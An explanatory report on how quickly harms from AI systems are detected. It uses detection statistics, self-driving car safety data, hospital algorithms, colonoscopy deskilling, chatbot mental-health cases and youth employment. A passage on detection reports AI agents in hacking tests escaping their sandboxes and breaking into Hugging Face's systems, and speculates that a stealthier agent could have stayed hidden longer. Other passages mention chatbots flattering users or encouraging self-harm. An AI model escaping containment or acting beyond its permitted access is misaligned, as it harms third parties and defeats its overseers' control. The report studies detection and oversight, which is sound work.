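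X knew about the problem almost immediately. At the start of January, its Safety account posted a statement addressed to people using Grok in this way, quoted in Cress and McMahon's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (2026). The British regulator Ofcom contacted X around 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Ireland's regulator was by then discussing the reports with the European Commission. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

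The technical fix came later. On 14 January the British prime minister told Parliament that X was taking action, and X then announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the measures applied only where such images are illegal. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. Ofcom welcomed the measures but kept its investigation open.

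The regulator stepped in about 11 days after 25 December and opened its investigation after 18 days. X announced the block after 20 or 21 days. X had known about the problem for roughly two of those three weeks, so earlier detection would have made little difference. Pressure from regulators and politicians probably did more to bring about the block.

Because the misuse appeared in public posts, it was easy to see, and an outside researcher could count it without help from X, which is rarely possible with a chatbot. This visibility may also have influenced what X fixed first. According to Taylor Wessing, the changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the separate Grok Assistant. Outsiders cannot count images made in private sessions and never posted, so the known cases are probably only part of the total.

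### What separates days from months

A victim who can see a harm will often report it. Flattery and sexualised images appeared on people's screens, but a break-in usually shows up only in technical records, so the victim needs good monitoring to spot it. Hugging Face had such monitoring, and the agents that broke in were unusually easy to notice. They took about 17,600 recorded actions, many of which failed, and a Cloud Security Alliance analysis that Gallagher and colleagues cite found that they were clumsy and made little effort to hide. A stealthier agent might have stayed in Hugging Face's systems for much longer. The Claude break-ins, by comparison, involved only seven test runs across four incidents.

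Victims also need to know that an AI system was responsible and whose it was. This was easy with ChatGPT and Grok because the product's name was next to the output. It was much harder for Hugging Face, which knew it was dealing with an AI agent but needed OpenAI's evidence to identify the source. It was harder still with the malicious package, which the registry removed in about an hour without discovering where it came from. Anthropic therefore received no warning and could not use the incident to prevent others.

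Logs make the link much easier to establish, but they don't shorten the wait before someone checks them. Anthropic's transcripts had contained the evidence for months, and when the company searched them, it had an answer in a day. Without them, it might never have been able to identify the victims. Some fast-acting harms leave no such record. For example, someone who makes sexualised images with an open-weight model on their own computer creates no log that a company or regulator could search.

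Reading the logs therefore has to be someone's job. OpenAI's staff were watching closely in the two days after the GPT-4o update, when they thought something might need attention. Nobody was watching Anthropic's hacking tests in the same way, because Anthropic and its partner both believed the tests had no internet access. People tend to watch where they expect trouble, so harms from mistaken assumptions are found by accident or after a warning from elsewhere.

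In the summer of 2026, such warnings passed from one company to the next. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, which helped OpenAI recognise its own role on 20 July. OpenAI's announcement the next day led Anthropic to search its transcripts, and Anthropic found the January case while preparing those transcripts for METR. Reuters' sources said OpenAI found further escapes when it widened its own investigation, although one source said these were limited. If Hugging Face had missed the original intrusion, the Claude break-ins might have stayed hidden much longer.

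The person reading the logs must also understand what an alert means and have the authority to act on it. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June, correctly traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue. When another alert led them to the same kind of test on 19 July, they began shutting it down, but the agents had already gotten into Hugging Face.

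## How much use does it take to tell a rare or gradual harm from chance?

A harm that never happens without AI will probably show up within a few hundred thousand uses, even if it is very rare. If AI only makes an existing problem slightly more common, detecting the increase can take data from tens of millions of people. When people can find a harm only by comparing rates, they can't detect it until they have enough data, however carefully they look. Slow-acting harms also take time to appear, and adding more users doesn't shorten that time.

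### Harms that never happen otherwise

Suppose that each use of an AI system has a probability p of causing a certain harm, and that people use the system n times. One use passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and all n uses do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harm is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations before release has a 10% chance of producing it at least once. With 100,000 conversations the chance is 63%, and with 300,000 it is 95%. A product that handles ten million conversations a day would cause about 100 such harms on its first day. A developer can therefore test a model in good faith and still learn of a fault only after release.

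The same formula also gives an upper limit on the rate of a harm that hasn't been observed. If n uses produce no harm, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300,000 harmless conversations, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000.

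Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, but only after reviewers check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed their patients. These checks matter because the rule is valid only if someone would have noticed any harm that occurred.

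It also averages over everyone in the sample, which can hide a high risk to a few people. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule applies to subgroups too. If only 3,000 of the 300,000 harmless conversations were with teenagers, the limit for teenagers is one in 1,000, a hundred times higher than the limit for the whole sample.

### Harms that also happen without AI

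The rule of three is little help with harms such as self-harm or bad financial decisions, because some cases will occur among users anyway. The planners of a safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled emergency painkiller, faced this problem. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have shown that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But the planners expected about 16 of those patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of patients who did not receive it.

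The standard formula for the number of people that such a comparison needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the share who suffer the outcome without AI (the background rate), and p₂ is the share who suffer it with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if AI makes no difference, the study has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so if AI raises the rate from p₁ to p₂, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

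Suppose the background rate is 10 cases per 100,000 people over the study period. If AI doubles the rate to 20, the study needs about 235,000 people in each group. There would be about 24 expected cases in the group without AI and 47 in the group with it, a gap that chance would seldom produce. If AI raises the rate only from 10 to 11, the study needs about 16.5 million people in each group, with about 1,650 expected cases without AI and 1,815 with it. In smaller groups, random variation would easily hide the difference.

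The formula divides by the square of the increase, so it takes up to a hundred times as many people to detect an effect one tenth as large. The background rate matters almost as much. In every row of the table below, AI harms one extra person in 100,000.

| Cases per 100,000 without AI | Cases per 100,000 with AI | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 users, for a 95% chance of at least one case |
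| 1 | 2 | 2.4 million in each group |
| 10 | 11 | 16.5 million in each group |
| 100 | 101 | 158 million in each group |

Each row has the same number of victims, but those in the last row would be almost impossible to find by counting. People would quickly detect the harm if a chatbot gave users an entirely new disease, but they might never detect it if the chatbot added the same number of cases to a common one.

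### What self-driving cars have shown

Self-driving cars provide the best real test of these calculations, because their operators know how far each car has driven and, in the United States, must report crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. They used the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

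| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

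The top row uses the rule of three again, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles. All these figures are too low because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not prove that any company's cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

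The figure of 275 million miles also applies only to a test with no deaths. A test that allows for one death needs about 435 million miles, and the testers have to choose that distance in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses a similar rule in the vehicle safety standard ISO 21448, explains that extending a test after a failure makes it too easy for an unsafe car to pass.

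By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. These differences are much larger than the 20% that Kalra and Paddock assumed, so they took much less driving to establish.

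Waymo compiled those figures itself, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion from less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, reports its study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

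Deaths are still too rare to test. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, a company whose cars cut deaths by 80% would need to drive about 580 million miles, roughly twice Waymo's total, to have an 80% chance of showing that its cars were safer than human drivers.

Results for single cities can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning that it had none in either. In Los Angeles, it drove 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three puts its rate below about 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it drove only 8.6 million miles, so its rate could be as high as 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is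 encouraging, but it does not show on its own that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries there than human drivers do.

Rapid deployment of self-driving cars exposes more people to any fault, but it also produces evidence about safety sooner. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that at that rate the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo then expanded, driving about 220 million miles in the 18 months after the IIHS study period.

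Even for self-driving cars, comparing crash rates with those of human drivers took a lot of work, because people fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS researchers read the reports one by one and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to have told the police. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Abraham and colleagues found about 1.67 incidents per million miles over 23.4 million self-driving miles in California, but this was too little data to establish whether the rate was rising or falling.

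### When most harms go unreported

No chatbot company publishes anything like Waymo's crash record, so outsiders depend mainly on voluntary reports. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and harms one in every 100,000 of them each month. That is 100 people a month, and if 1% of them report the harm, there is one report a month.

Now suppose that the company replaces the model every two months, which is close to the recent pace at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each version would then harm 200 people and draw two reports on average. Because reports arrive irregularly, about 14% of versions (e^(−2)) would harm 200 people without drawing any reports. About 41% would draw at most one, and a company could easily dismiss a single report as an isolated complaint.

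By the rule of three, zero reports are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of up to three. If only 1% of victims report, up to 300 people could have been harmed even though there were no reports.

The company also couldn't reliably tell a version that was twice as harmful from an ordinary one. The more harmful version would receive four reports on average, but 24% of such versions would receive two or fewer, and 14% of ordinary versions would receive four or more.

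Real reporting rates may be even lower than 1%. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that in 2025 there were about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, and only six concerned individual people. This rough estimate of 4 million extends OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots, and many of the conversations may have led to no injury. But even if the estimate is far too high, the database missed almost all of these failures.

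The same study lists six stages between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and accepted as relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each stage, fewer than 2% of harms would end up in the database.

Such losses would matter less if the share of harms reported stayed constant, because a doubling of harm would still double the reports. But that share changes with publicity. A lawsuit or a television programme can prompt dozens of reports of old cases at once, and people may blame the current model for harms that began under its predecessors.

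### What pooling versions gains and what it hides

When each version has too few reports to judge, reports from several versions can be pooled. In the example, there would be about 12 reports across the six versions over a year, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100,000. Pooling is therefore a good way to learn that a product line causes some harm, and roughly how much.

Combining reports from all six versions is a poor way to find one bad version. If one were three times as harmful as the rest, the year's expected total would rise from 12 reports to 16. Chance alone produces 16 or more in about one year out of six, so that total would give little reason to investigate. If the company counted each version's reports separately, the bad version would average six a year. An ordinary version would average two, and would receive six or more less than 2% of the time. Separate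 counts would give the company a reasonable chance of spotting the bad version, though in nearly half of cases that version would still receive fewer than six reports.

Waymo pools data from all of its software releases because, it says, smaller portions would have less statistical power. It adds that most of the miles are recent, which makes the pooled rate less out of date than it might seem. Koopman objects that arguments from mileage wrongly assume that software updates never introduce new defects.

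A pooled crash rate can miss a dangerous fault. NetChoice, a technology industry group, recounts that school districts in Austin and Atlanta documented Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo traced this to a software fault, updated its fleet and issued a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The fault would have been very hard to find in Waymo's overall injury figures, which remained far better than those of human drivers. The districts found it because they were looking at one dangerous act, which is visible each time it happens, whether or not it hurts anyone.

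### Why extra users cannot shorten a latent period

The calculations so far count all exposure equally. A million people who use a chatbot for one month and 83,000 people who use it for a year both contribute about a million user-months. The two groups are equally informative about a harm that can occur in any conversation. But if the harm is a dependency that takes a year to develop, the first group could not contain any cases, even if it were a hundred times larger.

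A large user base can create false confidence. Suppose that a harm takes six months of use to develop, and that a chatbot with 10 million users has been out for two months. That is 20 million user-months with no cases. Someone who applied the rule of three carelessly would conclude that the rate is below one in 6.7 million user-months, but nobody has yet used the chatbot long enough to be harmed. The company has about 40 times as many users as it would need to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, but it still has to wait at least four more months for the first typical case.

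Extra users help a little if the latent period varies from person to person. A larger group will include more people who are unusually vulnerable or use the product unusually heavily, so the first cases may appear sooner. However, these early cases show only that the harm is possible. To learn how common it is among ordinary users, researchers still have to wait until those users have had time to develop it.

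Rapid growth makes gradual harms harder to detect. If a product's user numbers double every six months and nobody leaves, only a quarter of its current users have used it for a year or more. For a harm that takes a year to develop, dividing the known cases by all current users would give about a quarter of the actual risk to people who keep using the product. The apparent rate would rise when growth slowed, even if the product had not changed.

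A long latent period also makes it harder to link a harm to a particular model. If a company releases a new version every two months, a person who becomes dependent after a year has used six versions. A researcher might show that the product caused the harm but not which version did, or whether any one version would have been enough to cause it.

### When there is nobody left to compare with

The two-group formula needs a group of people who do not use the technology. As more people adopt it, that group shrinks and becomes less typical.

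Even if almost everyone used AI, the number of non-users would not be the main obstacle to detecting a large increase in a rare harm. If the group of users is very large, about 78,000 non-users are enough to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000. A country of 50 million adults in which 98% used AI would still have a million non-users. Detecting a rise from 10 to 11 would take about 7.8 million, so the country would have too few non-users to detect such a small increase.

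The greater difficulty is that the last people to adopt a technology differ from everyone else. They may be older, poorer or in worse health, or they may avoid AI because of a bad experience. If their background rate of harm is 20 per 100,000 for such reasons, and AI has doubled the users' rate from 10 to 20, the two groups will have the same rate. Collecting more data would only make researchers more confident in the mistaken conclusion that AI had no effect.

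In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) consider it already essentially impossible to find people who don't use social media and who represent the general population. Researchers often ask existing users to stop for a few weeks instead, but this tests only whether the effects of past use wear off quickly. If long-time users of a language-learning app stopped for a week, they would lose little fluency, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the app had taught them nothing. A harm that took years to build up could also persist through a short break.

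A technology may also affect non-users through other people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a US experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. It led to about 60,000 extra votes among those who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. A student who never uses a chatbot may still do worse in a class where everybody else uses one. When a harm spreads like this, comparing users with non-users makes it look smaller than it is, even if the non-users are a representative group.

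The comparison group can disappear long before everyone uses AI. METR (2026) describes a trial, begun in August 2025, in which 57 experienced programmers submitted tasks and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The trial measured working speed rather than harm, but it needed the same kind of comparison. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. METR concluded that its data no longer reliably showed how much AI speeds up programmers, and that the heaviest users were the most likely to be missing.

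METR had completed a similar trial with data from February to June 2025, so the problem became serious within months. A comparison group can therefore disappear in the occupation where it matters most even while most enterprises still do not use AI, as in the EU in 2025.

When a technology reaches different places at different times, researchers can still make some comparisons between places that have it and places that don't yet. Facebook opened to one US college after another, and researchers used the gaps to estimate its effect on students' mental health. Releasing an AI model worldwide on one day leaves no such gaps. Organisations that adopt AI slowly do create them, but researchers can use them only if they record how people are doing before adoption starts.

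## How long have slow-acting harms taken to show up?

In the cases with clear dates, the first evidence from controlled studies or population data appeared between ten months and about six years after an AI system entered wide use. The harm took less time than that to build up. In several cases it existed almost immediately, but nobody had made the measurement that would have revealed it.

A delay in detecting a harm is mostly due to a lack of measurement if someone who measured the right thing from the start would have found the harm early. Any time before the harm existed counts as latent period. Two hospital algorithms made the same mistakes from their first day, whereas the shortage of entry-level jobs in some occupations took years to develop. Loss of clinical skill and mental-health harms from chatbots fall in between.

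### Hospital predictions that nobody checked

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on patient data from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, June 2021) was the first large outside evaluation. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 67% of these cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

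By then, Michigan's copy of the model had been producing scores for at least two and a half years. Sepsis develops within hours or days, so the hospital did not need to wait for the harm to build up. It had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so it could have estimated the share of cases the model caught (33%) to within about six percentage points by comparing a single month's alerts and diagnoses.

The evaluation measured the model's accuracy, not injury to patients. Doctors recognise many cases of sepsis without an alert, so a missed alert does not always delay treatment. But the model did not help much with the cases doctors were slow to treat. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time.

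The second algorithm went unexamined for longer. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores it gave patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated that as a measure of need. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

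Nearly six years, and possibly more, passed between the first of those scores and the study. An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the harm sooner, because the algorithm predicted costs well. Someone had to compare the scores with how ill the patients were, and the hospital had the records to do this from the start.

The maker of the risk algorithm confirmed the disparity using data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. That version reduced the bias by 84%. Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

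Hospitals have changed less. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias, the kind of fault that Obermeyer's team had found four years earlier. Since January 2025, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how they developed and tested their predictive models. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping this requirement.

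### Doctors who get used to AI

Doctors can lose skill by relying on AI, but only after they have used it for a while. The main study of this harm suggests that three months may be enough, though the result took more than three years to publish.

Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The system marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and a trial determined which days it was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The study left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors who took part had each done more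 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study's main measure was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). It fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes during the same winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within six weeks of the system's arrival at all four clinics. The clinics could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the system arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, but there are no data on how long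 they spent on each examination. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

Another of the study's results fits that last possibility. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found before the clinics had AI. Earlier trials found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become worse even with AI's help, there may have been fewer adenomas to find, or the difference could be chance.

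The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, who account for about two thirds of the missing detections, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the large drops at the two clinics with the highest starting rates could have happened because unusually high results tend to be followed by results closer to the average. Doctors found about as many *advanced adenomas*, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before.

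Given these objections, the study is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, but it is a good reason to run a randomised trial, which Budzyń and colleagues also call for. They point out that ordinary trials, which compare colonoscopies with and without AI, could hide the problem. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, these trials will make AI look more helpful than it is.

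Nearly all of the delay came after the harm, if it was one, had occurred. The last colonoscopy in the study took place on 9 March 2022. The researchers finished collecting the records in October 2022, and the journal published the paper on 12 August 2025, 41 months after the last colonoscopy. The adenoma detection rate is a standard quality measure, so clinics could have tracked it every month. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had warned of the risk of deskilling in 2019, but when Budzyń's team searched the medical literature up to November 2024, they found no original research on it in colonoscopy.

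The response so far has mostly been discussion. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology a month after it came out.

### Chatbots and mental health

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's main model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Over those 15 months, some people talked to it every day about their private lives.

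The first prominent lawsuit over a death came in October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her son had started using the app in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought the first such case against OpenAI. Their son had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents blame GPT-4o, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

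The first boy had used a chatbot for about ten months before he died, and a lawsuit followed eight months later. The second had used one for about seven months before he died, and a lawsuit followed four and a half months later. The harm may have begun before the deaths, so the latent periods may have been shorter than ten and seven months. The California parents allege that OpenAI's automatic systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, starting in December 2024. If so, the company had a signal about four months before he died.

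Neither case has established that a chatbot caused a death. Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether its chatbot caused the death. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 cannot have contributed to either death, because both boys died before its release.

The first controlled evidence on GPT-4o came in March 2025, ten months after the model's release and before the California lawsuit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 participants to use GPT-4o for four weeks through text or one of two kinds of voice. It also randomly assigned the type of conversation they had. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

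However, the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study had no group without a chatbot. Four weeks is also much shorter than the seven and ten months of use in the lawsuits.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that 0.07% of all ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fell into more than one group. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

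The 0.15% figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Serious thoughts of suicide are common in the general population (about 5% of US adults have them in a given year), and OpenAI did not compare ChatGPT users with people who do not use it. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those mistakes would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

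The figures cover ChatGPT when GPT-5 was its default model, so they don't measure how common these conversations were when GPT-4o was the default. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on severe mental-health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Two clinicians rating the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

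Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August did not fix the problem immediately, because GPT-5 had serious weaknesses of its own. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October, eight weeks after its release (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). In OpenAI's automatic tests on severe mental-health symptoms, the August version gave acceptable answers 27% of the time and the updated version 92%. OpenAI picks unusually hard cases for these tests, so ordinary failure rates would be much lower.

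Some of the delay came from a lack of measurement. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it did not announce until October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, that its standard safety tests would also cover emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies.

Two studies from early 2026 cover larger or more clinical groups. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Those who used generative AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but a single survey cannot show whether the AI use or the depression came first. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have had harmful consequences, most often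 by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, because doctors who don't ask about chatbot use are unlikely to record it.

Neither study ties its results to a particular model. Both used data from before GPT-5's release, when most ChatGPT users would have been using GPT-4o or an earlier model, but the people studied may have used other companies' chatbots. By the time the studies appeared, GPT-5 had been ChatGPT's default for months.

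Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that weaknesses in earlier research also led people to misunderstand the harms of social media, and that studies of AI and young people need to correct those weaknesses.

OpenAI's response came faster than the population evidence. It updated its GPT-5 model 38 days after the California lawsuit. OpenAI took longer to remove GPT-4o. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying users within days after many complained. It finally removed GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 21 months after release.

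Removing an AI product can also hurt people. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out about 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. Posts about grief over discontinued AI companions increased steadily during that period. The total is too high, because 30% of the posts the researchers checked by hand did not belong in the set. Reddit users are also younger and more often male than the general population. Still, the posts point to a gradual harm of the kind that incident databases tend to miss.

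### Entry-level jobs

Reduced hiring is harder to detect than layoffs because the people a firm would have hired in the past have no way of knowing they missed out on a job. Researchers can find this harm only by comparing groups over time.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the first version of the best-known study of AI and employment appeared in August 2025, almost 33 months later. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates the study with data to June 2026. The study uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers. It ranks occupations by *AI exposure*, roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and follows employment in each group.

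Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. Starting from the 13% that many people remember from the first version would wrongly put the growth at six points, because that figure came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm.

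The fall in young people's employment grew gradually because firms hired fewer of them and did not dismiss more. Suppose people join a firm at 22 and leave the young age group at 26. If the firm cuts its intake by a fifth, the group shrinks by only 5% in the first year and takes four years to shrink by the full fifth. A sudden change in hiring would therefore take years to show up fully in employment, even if researchers had perfect data.

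It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations, including interest rates, which began rising in March 2022. Among firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18% behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure. The gap also remained when they excluded technology firms or adjusted for remote work.

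Adjusting for education made a bigger difference. After adjustments for education, interest rates and remote work together, the gap was only about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% shortfall to a 10% advantage. That range is consistent with either no effect or a large one. Adjusting for education could hide a real effect, because AI may replace the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring. But the adjustment could be right if firms had another reason to hire fewer graduates.

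The strongest evidence that AI caused the losses is how they vary between occupations. Young workers' employment fell most where people mainly used Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to assist with their own work. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. However, employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

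Job advertisements in Europe show similar timing. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an analysis of French vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. Vacancies in exposed occupations began to fall behind in the third quarter of 2023. Three years later, an extra ten percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4% lower vacancy growth, and the results for Germany and Sweden were similar. But in France, vacancies requiring more than four years' experience fell about as far behind as those for beginners. This conflicts with the American finding that only young workers are affected, unless French firms are advertising fewer jobs for experienced staff while keeping the experienced staff they already employ.

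In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the estimate compares the actual 31.9 million jobs with the about 33.4 million there would have been if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people who were never hired, and say high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

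The size of such a shortfall depends heavily on the chosen trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, put it at roughly 3 million. But it used the trend from 2015 to 2019, which leaves out the 2008 financial crisis, and apparently a somewhat broader set of jobs. Neither number measures the effect of AI, since both include the effects of everything that has held back white-collar hiring since 2019.

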